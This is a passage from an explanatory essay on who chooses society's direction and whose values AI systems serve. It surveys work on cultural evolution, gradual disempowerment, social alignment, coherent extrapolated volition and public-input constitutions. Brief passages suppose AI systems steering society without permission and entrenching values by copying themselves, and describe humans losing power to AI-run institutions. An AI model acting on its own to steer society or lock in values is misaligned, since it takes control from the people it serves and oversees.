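Critics should also be careful with the middle figure, because states that never manage to form a common government will probably find other agreements hard too. Someone who thinks strong coordination has even odds overall should therefore put its chance of failing in such a world above one half, which raises the result. Since all the inputs are guesses, the formula seems more useful for finding where two people disagree than for predicting anything.

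Preventing an evolutionary future could also be worse than having one. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who warned that a totalitarian world government might be very stable, because nobody could see a better way of life elsewhere and no rival would punish it for stagnating. It would also leave dissidents with nowhere to go. Humanity would have more power to choose its direction, but individuals could no longer choose to live in a different society.

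### What steering would require

Owen Cotton-Barratt and Raymond Douglas, in *On the emergence of history's reins*, expect that somebody will eventually steer history. In their account, the best explanation of the world was physics ten billion years ago, biological evolution ten million years ago, and increasingly culture ten thousand years ago. Each of these forces produced the next without foresight. Early culture also developed largely this way, even though people themselves could look ahead. People made cheese, for instance, long before they knew about bacteria.

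People today can plan a moon landing or wipe out smallpox, but they rarely try to decide what international politics should look like in fifty years. Much of what shapes the world is a by-product of smaller choices. Millions of people like to eat meat, and markets have responded with factory farms that many find repugnant. People did choose some other forces, such as old constitutions, but can't easily change them.

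Deliberate steering means acting on preferences about the world as a whole, with enough foresight to anticipate which new forces will arise. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas use the term "Choice Transition" for the process by which such steering becomes dominant. They think the transition would probably be permanent, since a steering force could stop any rival that threatened to replace it. It would only need to control which new forces became powerful.

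They think steering a society requires people who understand the long-term effects of what they do, care about those effects, and can act together. This adds foresight and concern to Assadi's account, which deals mainly with coordination. The councillors who approved the bypass could coordinate, because they had a vote and a budget. But they didn't foresee the supermarket and the commuters, and perhaps they wouldn't have cared much about what the town would be like in forty years.

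People who disagree about a great deal can steer a society together, without a single chooser, if they notice a development that none of them wants and agree to prevent it. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas think a democracy with a sufficiently well-informed electorate could do this. But it is a fairly weak kind of choice, because avoiding futures that everybody dislikes doesn't settle which of the others to aim for, and a society that votes on those may run into Condorcet's cycles.

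AI could make it easier to steer a society by predicting the effects of policies and by negotiating for people who don't have time to talk to everyone affected. For example, two governments could each give secret information to AI negotiators, then delete the negotiators once there is a deal. AI systems might also partly steer society themselves, with or without permission. And by replacing workers, they could concentrate power, because elites would have less need of the workers' cooperation.

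AI could also take away people's ability to steer their society. A company today can make money while respecting its owners' scruples, partly because its competitors can't expand overnight and have owners and staff with consciences of their own. Firms run by AI might expand much faster and lack such scruples. Anyone who cared about something besides growth would then lose out to competitors, much as foragers did. If AI also speeds up research, people may have little time to react to these changes.

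Cotton-Barratt and Douglas think that a Choice Transition is very likely at some point, for some agent or group of agents. They don't present the transition as good in itself, and their list of who might end up steering includes an immortal dictator and a coalition of AI systems as well as a democratic world republic.

### Choosing for people not yet born

In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), which Cotton-Barratt and Douglas quote, C. S. Lewis argued that what people call humanity's power over nature is really power that some people have over others. Each generation shapes the next by what it builds and teaches, and the next resists by rebelling against tradition. If one generation ever learned to make its descendants into whatever it liked, everyone born afterwards would be weaker than their ancestors, however impressive their machines. Lewis expected only a few people within that generation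 to hold this power.

Suppose the residents of the invented town ban lorries with a rule that no later council can repeal, and arrange the schools so that no child ever wants to repeal it. The people who live there a century later haven't chosen anything, although one could say that the town has chosen its future.

Lewis also thought that people who could produce any conscience they liked would have no standard left for deciding which to produce, so they would follow their impulses. This is less convincing, because they would have grown up with values and could question some of them while relying on others, as Kymlicka said of individuals. Lewis's point about power doesn't depend on this claim, since a small group with excellent values would still be deciding for everyone else.

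How serious this is depends on how long the decisions last. William MacAskill discusses this in an essay on persistent path-dependence, part of the 2025 series *Better Futures* from the research organisation Forethought. He argues that events in the coming decades could have lasting effects on how well the future goes, partly because advanced AI could keep institutions and their aims in place. People often assume instead that the effects of their actions fade over time, unless those actions cause or prevent extinction.

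Assadi describes how this might work. Until now, rulers have died and their successors have disagreed with them, and written instructions have been lost or have failed to convey everything their author meant. A sufficiently capable AI system could store a complex set of values without errors, copy itself instead of ageing, and return to an earlier version if its goals drifted. He would count this as humanity choosing its future if some group of humans had decided the systems' goals. Lewis would object to calling that group humanity, particularly if it consisted of a few officials and company executives.

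Path-dependence by itself doesn't show that anyone chose a society's direction, because an accident can have lasting effects if it happens just before things become hard to change. AI systems could preserve a careless compromise as reliably as a considered plan.

### Cultures that no longer die out

The economist Robin Hanson is worried about too little competition. In *Our Big Oops*, he argues that humanity owes its success to natural selection among cultures, and that people have accidentally stopped it from working. Selection works only if there are many different cultures, the ones with harmful customs shrink or disappear, and customs and circumstances change slowly enough for it to keep up.

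In the interview *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, Hanson explains why he thinks the world met these conditions three hundred years ago. There were hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, each with perhaps a thousand people around a village. They were conservative and lived close to starvation. If one adopted a damaging custom, war or famine soon let its neighbours take over. Governments later forced these villages into a few hundred nations, and national elites have since grown so alike that he speaks of a single world culture. The world economy used to double about once in a thousand years and now doubles in less than twenty. Cultures hardly ever die now, because the world is peaceful and wealthy.

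Hanson accepts that people still innovate quickly in business and technology. An office worker can try a new way of arranging her notes, and colleagues will copy it if it works. But she can't try out her own rules for shared documents, because the whole company must follow the same ones. Those rules improve mainly when companies with bad ones lose business to companies with better ones. Hanson thinks norms about marriage, schooling and work are like the company's rules, but most of the world now shares the same norms, so there is little competition to weed out bad ones. He calls change in these norms "cultural drift" when selection doesn't keep it in check, and he blames it for falling birth rates, among other things.

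He expects that if present trends continued for centuries, the world's population would fall, innovation would stop, and small religious groups with many children, such as the Amish, would come to dominate. A group of 300,000 people that doubled every twenty years would number nearly 10 billion after three centuries. This would require the group's children to stay and keep having large families, which becomes harder to believe as the group grows and has to run hospitals and power stations.

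*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* follows these steps but questions why drift is a problem. Hanson answers that people can't achieve what they hope to through their descendants if their way of life dies out. This is a reason to care about survival, but not to treat success in competition as a sign of a good society, since the early farmers' well-adapted cultures left them hungrier and sicker.

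Hanson also counts some of the clearest attempts at steering as drift. He complains that modern heroes are activists who push for changes unrelated to what helps a culture survive. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas count the campaign against slavery as one of humanity's significant efforts to shape the world. The abolitionists weren't responding to selection, and they knew what they wanted. Hanson could reply, probably correctly, that hardly anyone chose the combined effect of all such campaigns. His proposed remedies are no easier than Assadi's. The world could split into many small, isolated cultures or return to poverty and war, but he admits that these would do severe harm and might not work.

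### Institutions that stop needing people

Hanson and Assadi disagree about whether competition is the danger or the cure. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) side with Assadi in seeing it as the danger. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, they describe how competition could take away the influence people do have, even if AI systems never rebel or suddenly improve.

"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well because people deliberately influence them, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people to work and think. Someone in a rich country can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas all want to be paid, and because they have earned some money themselves. In the United States, consumers account for about 70 percent of spending, and workers receive about 60 percent of national income.

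Suppose AI systems become better and cheaper than people at nearly all this work. Companies that insist on human managers lose business to companies that don't. Wages shrink, strikes lose their force, and firms produce a smaller share of their goods for people to buy. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens think. Residents' threat to leave, which Hirschman calls exit, also weakens if the council's best taxpayers are data centres.

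People might try to use politics to protect their place in the economy, but companies that profit from AI would spend some of their profits influencing politics and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a milder result, in which people remain rich but control less and less of what happens, from an extreme one in which they can't afford land, energy or food. David Duvenaud, a co-author, argued in an interview with Robert Wiblin in August 2025 that this could happen even if AI systems faithfully did what their operators wanted, without anyone having asked for the overall result.

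This partly answers Garfinkel. Earlier generations may never have chosen their society's direction, but their rulers needed them, and a state that let too many of its people starve eventually collapsed. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI will remove this limit on how bad an unchosen future can get. The limit never protected people very well, since slave societies badly needed labour and still treated the labourers terribly, but no society could do without people altogether.

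Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the argument treats technology as a force acting on a passive society, where every feedback loop makes things worse and people slide towards disaster without organising any opposition. He says people respond to what they expect as well as to what has already happened. A rumour can ruin a sound bank because customers rush to withdraw their money. The expectation of powerful AI could likewise provoke mass movements and political conflict before the technology arrives. He calls a sudden social break of this kind a social singularity.

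Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and organise. They answer that it would be hard, because as people lose economic power they also find it harder to resist in politics and culture. This is a reason to expect resistance to fail late in the process, when workers have little left to withhold. The argument is much weaker early on, and Jedlička predicts an early reaction. Public opposition has held back nuclear power in many countries, which suggests that he could be right, though a country that gave up AI might fall further behind its rivals than one that gave up reactors.

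Jedlička's objection makes it less certain that people will lose their influence, but it doesn't show that they will choose what their society becomes. He expects conflict to make the future branch, reverse or change abruptly. A conflict between a movement to ban AI and a government determined to build it could end in an outcome neither wanted.

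## Who sets the values that AI systems serve

An AI system can do exactly what its operator wants and still harm other people. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, call a system directly aligned if its goals fit its operator's, and socially aligned if its goals fit those of society, taking into account the welfare of everyone the system affects.

One of their examples is Mark, who builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network for longer. It works, but it also makes users more politically polarised. If this dismays Mark, direct alignment has failed, because he gave the system too narrow a goal and it damaged something else he cares about. If he hears about the polarisation and carries on, social alignment has failed, because the system serves him well but harms other people. The software and its effects are the same in both cases. In the first case, an engineer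 could help Mark state his goal better, but in the second, it would probably take a law or public pressure to make him change course.

Direct alignment assumes that the operator has goals, and social alignment assumes that society does too. Korinek and Balwit use a partial social ranking because Condorcet's cycles and Arrow's theorem make a complete one hard to obtain. They call a system socially aligned if its choices never go against a ranking that society generally agrees on.

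Suppose a haulier in the invented town uses an AI system to plan routes, and it sends every lorry down the High Street because that is quickest. The system is directly aligned with the haulier. All 100 residents would prefer either of two other routes, one past the school and one through the next village. A socially aligned system would therefore avoid the High Street. But the residents don't agree on which of the other two routes is better, so the haulier or the software company chooses between them.

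If only unanimous agreement counted, a single objector could block any ranking. Korinek and Balwit therefore also count near-universal agreement, but this can make the ranking inconsistent. If 90 percent of people prefer A to B and 90 percent prefer B to C, perhaps only 80 percent prefer A to C. With ten options, the ranking can even form a cycle. If ten people rank the options in the same circular order, each starting from a different option, nine of the ten will prefer each option to the next one round the circle.

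Agreement also tends to shrink as a group grows. People in the next village would rather have lorries on the High Street than on their own road. If they count as part of society, there is no longer general agreement that the village route is better.

### Whose values, and how to find them

Whether to count the villagers is one of three decisions that Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, says a designer must make before an AI system can follow society's values:

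- Standing: whose values count?
- Measurement: how does the system find out what each of them values?
- Aggregation: how does it combine the results into one view?

The designer can't leave these decisions to the system. If it asked people who should count, it would first have to decide whom to ask. Baum compares this to elections, in which those who already have the vote decide who else gets it. American women, for instance, got the vote because men voted to give it to them.

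Standing, or whose values count, matters most for those who can't speak up. About a quarter of the world's people are under 15, and future generations could vastly outnumber everyone alive. A system designed to count only living adults may favour using up resources now, but counting future people requires someone to guess what they will want. Baum also considers giving AI systems standing of their own, but they are easy to copy and could soon outvote everyone else.

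People's values are difficult to measure because their opinions and behaviour often conflict. Baum describes an environmentalist who drives fast. A self-driving car that copied her driving would also go fast, whereas one designed to drive as she thinks she should would save energy. Either car could plausibly be said to follow her values. He also cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount future gains and losses. The estimated rates ran from −6 percent, which makes the future matter more than the present, to infinity, which gives the future no weight. Much of this variation seems to come from the studies' methods.

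Some values are also hard to combine. One person may think that heavy pollution must never be allowed, while another thinks that nobody may ever tell him how to drive. The system can't weigh these values against each other if it treats both as infinitely strong, but if it caps their strength, it misrepresents what both people believe.

People can also exploit each of these decisions. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (2024), Baum points out that a designer could give standing only to her allies or ask loaded questions. Others could change the society whose values the system follows. In his most extreme example, someone kills everyone who disagrees with him, so a system that follows the values of the living adopts the killer's. Forced assimilation can have a similar effect.

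Education also changes what people value, often for the better, so a designer needs a standard for telling good influence from bad. Baum argues that the designer can't derive this standard from society's values, because the influence has changed those values. The same problem arises with the residents who arranged their schools so that no child would ever want to repeal their lorry ban.

Baum concludes that following society's values doesn't spare designers from making ethical choices of their own. This is right, but a designer who asks a thousand people and follows their answers still has less control over the result than one who asks nobody.

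### Adding up preferences

The most familiar proposal treats society's will as an aggregate of people's preferences, which an AI system should work out and then satisfy. Baum and Slavkovik observe in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that work on value alignment often relies on this kind of aggregation without saying so. For example, developers commonly ask many raters which of two answers they prefer, then train a model to give the kind of answer the raters preferred. When the raters disagree, the training blends their judgements without a stated voting rule.

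A designer who wants an explicit rule could add up people's utilities, as Harsanyi's theorem suggests, but would still have to make one person's utilities comparable with another's. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* examines a proposal to rescale each person's utilities so that everyone's have the same variance, a measure of how far they spread around their average. This rescaling gives extra influence to people who care intensely about one thing.

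Suppose six people have to choose among 100 options. Five of them like the same 50 options, which they score at 1, and dislike the rest, which they score at −1. The sixth, Bob, cares only about getting one particular option, which the others dislike. For his scores to have the same variance as theirs, that option must get 9.95 and each of the others about −0.10.

| | Bob's score | Score from each of the other five | Total |
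|---|---|---|---|
| The option Bob wants | 9.95 | −1 | 4.95 |
| An option the other five like | −0.10 | 1 | 4.90 |

Bob gets his way against five people. He may care more than they do, but the calculation doesn't show this, because the high score comes from the rescaling. If the system relied on what people told it, anyone could also gain influence by pretending to be like Bob.

### What people would want if they knew more

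The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) that a very powerful AI system should follow the wishes people would have under better conditions, rather than their current wishes. He gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside. The diamond is in box B, so in one sense Fred wants box B, although he would deny it.

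Yudkowsky applies this idea to humanity as a whole. Humanity's coherent extrapolated volition is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were and had "grown up farther together". Under his proposal, the AI system should act only where the resulting wishes agree. It should also be more cautious when a wish is hard to predict, contradicts itself or would make no sense to the person today.

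A strong wish among 10 percent of people could outweigh a weak and confused one among 60 percent, so this isn't majority rule. Stopping the system from doing something also takes less agreement than making it act. If people's wishes are too chaotic to predict, the system should shut down safely or call a programmer.

Arbital's later *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* explains what the system should do when people still disagree. If nearly everyone would want to go on living but people would still differ on pizza toppings, the system should protect their lives and not interfere with their choice of toppings. This resembles Korinek and Balwit's partial ranking, except that the agreement is between improved versions of people.

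One reason to include everyone is practical. If Alice wants the system to follow only her extrapolated wishes and Bob wants it to follow only his, neither can give Carol much reason to agree. The three of them can more easily agree to include everybody, especially before anyone knows what the result will be.

But somebody would have to decide how to improve people's wishes. Baum asks whether people should reflect alone or together, and for how long. He also doubts that longer reflection always leads to better views. The philosopher David Benatar, for instance, reasoned that it is wrong to have children, and humanity would end if everyone acted on that view.

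How to combine the wishes is also hard. Some proposals have people, or their improved versions, bargain over what the system will do. In one version, if they can't agree, the system picks one person at random and obeys them. In a note added in 2023, Arbital credits Thomas Cederborg with noticing how dangerous this is. Suppose 99 percent of people would create a world worth 1 to everyone else, and 1 percent would create a world worth −100 to everyone else. For a member of the majority, the expected value of the random choice is

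$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times (-100) = -0.01$$

She would be better off with a world worth nothing to her. The 1 percent could therefore demand almost everything in return for giving up their chance. This flaw is in one bargaining rule, not every version of the proposal, but it shows how much can depend on a technical detail.

A more basic difficulty is that people may not recognise the extrapolated wishes that the system follows on their behalf. Yudkowsky says he wouldn't believe a politician who claimed to follow someone's volition while that person protested. He thinks different precautions apply to a powerful AI system, which could make a dangerous mistake by taking people at their word. Still, people would have a say only through a prediction of what they would want, and they couldn't opt out by disagreeing with it. Arbital doesn't recommend the proposal for a first attempt at advanced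 AI, and the 2023 note expresses doubt that people with ordinary human intelligence should try it at all.

### Standards for particular roles

Both proposals look for one set of wishes that covers everything. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is the wrong aim. It proposes that each AI system meet standards suited to its social role, and that the people with a stake in that role negotiate those standards.

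On one view, a society needs many separate agreements for AI systems to serve it well, and these might differ from one role to another. It doesn't need a ranking of all possible futures. An AI tutor, for instance, should help a student understand her homework, even if she would prefer to have it done for her. A system that screens job applications should treat applicants fairly whatever the employer prefers. People who disagree about religion and politics can often agree about what makes a good tutor.

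This seems more achievable than a single sum of preferences, and it lets people give reasons for their views instead of just ranking the options. But the people with a stake in a role may have very unequal power. Employers can send lawyers to a negotiation about screening software, whereas next year's applicants don't yet know they will apply. If a committee decides what those applicants would have agreed to, the applicants can object, as Dworkin did to Rawls, that an imaginary agreement doesn't bind them.

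The proposal also works better for narrow roles than for broad ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that general-purpose assistants should live up to the ideal of a good assistant. But people ask such an assistant about abortion, tax and raising children, so agreeing on how it should answer could be almost as hard as agreeing on those subjects.

### Aligning institutions too

A good standard may have little effect if an institution has reasons to ignore it. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a social media user who wants meaningful contact with other people. The recommendation system records how long she spends on the site, the company counts her as a daily active user, and investors see quarterly revenue. The system may do just what the company wants while the user scrolls for hours and feels lonelier.

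Edelman and colleagues therefore want to align AI systems, companies, markets and governments with what people value, all at the same time. Better software would not be enough if Korinek and Balwit's Mark sincerely regretted the polarisation but would lose his job for reducing the time people spent on the site.

They also criticise two common ways of representing values. Preferences show that someone scrolls, but not whether she does it out of love or addiction. Written principles, such as Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI's Model Spec, leave much to interpretation. For example, a moderation system that follows a rule against slurs may ban members of a minority who call themselves by a slur they have reclaimed.

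Their alternative, "thick models of value", would record how values support one another and why people hold them. A system might then record that people value honesty partly because it makes trust possible. If a user asked for help with her health, an assistant could find out that she wanted energy and enjoyment rather than the longest possible life.

Edelman and colleagues say their approach doesn't impose any one idea of a good life. But it does require somebody to distinguish values from fads, addictions and social pressure. In Hannah's closed community, the elders might blame her doubts on bad company, while an outsider might attribute her obedience to pressure. A richer model could represent both explanations, but choosing between them would still require a judgement about what counts as undue pressure. Edelman and colleagues also acknowledge that their approach is still mostly theoretical.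 Reforming a company also requires power over it, which a better description of its users' values doesn't provide.

### Summaries of public opinion

Another group of proposals uses AI to help people work out together what they want. Revel and Pénigaud review several of these tools in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (2025). On the online platform Polis, participants write short statements and vote on each other's. An algorithm then looks for statements that attract support from people who otherwise disagree. More recent tools use language models to write the statements. DeepMind's Habermas Machine, for example, drafts statements for a group and predicts how each member would rate them, though its tests involved groups of only about five people.

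Revel and Pénigaud propose a tool called an AI Reflector. A language model would question each participant privately about her opinion, offer facts and opposing arguments, and let her revise it. A model would then summarise where the participants agreed and disagreed, and why. Like Riker, they don't think the people have a true will that exists apart from the procedure for finding it. In their view, a good summary works like a compass, which shows possible directions without fixing a route. Such a summary could still change a society by showing people that others share their views, as the public pledges against footbinding did.

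Revel and Pénigaud nevertheless warn against making the results binding. Voters can understand how officials count ballots, but nobody can easily check whether a language model gave every contribution equal weight. The model also can't take responsibility for its summary. This is less of a problem for citizens' assemblies, in which randomly selected people meet and draw up recommendations, because the members get to know each other and can defend their proposals in public. People who type their opinions separately don't form a group agent, even if the summary uses the word "we".

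They also worry that people might stop contesting an AI system's conclusions if they came to believe it knew what they wanted better than they did. A council could avoid some of these dangers by treating the summary as evidence and then voting. Residents would at least know whom to blame for the decision, and could vote the councillors out.

### When companies asked the public

AI companies have tried some of these methods. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans what rules a chatbot should follow. The sample roughly resembled the adult population in age, sex, income and region. Participants used Polis to contribute 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

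The researchers selected statements that had support in both main opinion groups and turned them into a public constitution. About half of its ideas also appeared in Anthropic's own constitution. The public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and on making the chatbot accessible to disabled people.

Anthropic then trained one model on each constitution. The two did about equally well on tests of mathematics and general knowledge, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's version showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories. The project remained an experiment, though Anthropic later used one principle from it, about respecting disability rights, for Claude 3.

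In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people in various countries to rank possible answers to questions on which people's values differ, and to explain their rankings. The rankings mostly agreed with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed amendments, then adopted some and rejected or postponed others. It used the public's input to change the document directly, whereas Anthropic had trained a separate model to see what difference public input made.

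These exercises show that companies can collect ordinary people's views and use them. But in both cases the company answered Baum's three questions itself, by deciding whom to ask, how to ask them and how to combine the answers. It also kept the right to ignore the result. Anthropic's method favoured statements that appealed to both groups, which left the most divisive questions for someone else to settle. Few of the people who use or are affected by these companies' products took part in either exercise.

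Revel and Pénigaud mention proposals to simulate citizens' assemblies and align AI systems with their conclusions. This would be cheaper than bringing real people together, but no citizen would take part.

### Who decides in late 2026

The companies that build the leading AI systems still write most of the rules that shape those systems' values. Businesses that use a model can adjust its behaviour within limits the companies set, and users can adjust it further. Korinek and Balwit warn that even a perfectly altruistic operator becomes a dictator when people's real preferences differ from what the operator thinks they are. A company that sincerely wants to benefit humanity can also misjudge what people want.

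Customers can opt out to some extent. Someone who dislikes a chatbot's values can switch to another, as households in Tiebout's model move to a different town. But a job applicant can't choose which system screens her application, and someone who never uses social media still lives among voters whom Mark's system has polarised.

In the European Union, elected politicians have some influence. The European Parliament and the member states' governments adopted the AI Act in 2024, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models by demanding information, evaluating models and fining the companies that provide them. The rules mainly concern transparency, copyright and serious risks, so companies still decide most of what a chatbot says about contested moral questions. A company can also avoid the rules by keeping its model out of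 the European market. Ingrid in Norway and Daniel in Malawi can't vote for the European Parliament because neither country is in the EU, though both may come to depend on models that these rules affect.

The United States has relied on voluntary promises from technology companies. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that President Trump and the heads of six companies had signed a White House accord covering internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. A company could decline to sign, but members of the public had no comparable choice about whether to rely on the companies' promises. The accord deals with how companies supervise themselves rather than whose values their systems should follow.

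Employees have also tried to exert influence, for example through their letter "Pacing the Frontier". They are better placed than most people to use what Hirschman called voice, because a company that ignores its researchers may lose them to a competitor. But employees can disagree with the public as much as their managers do, and the public can't vote them out.
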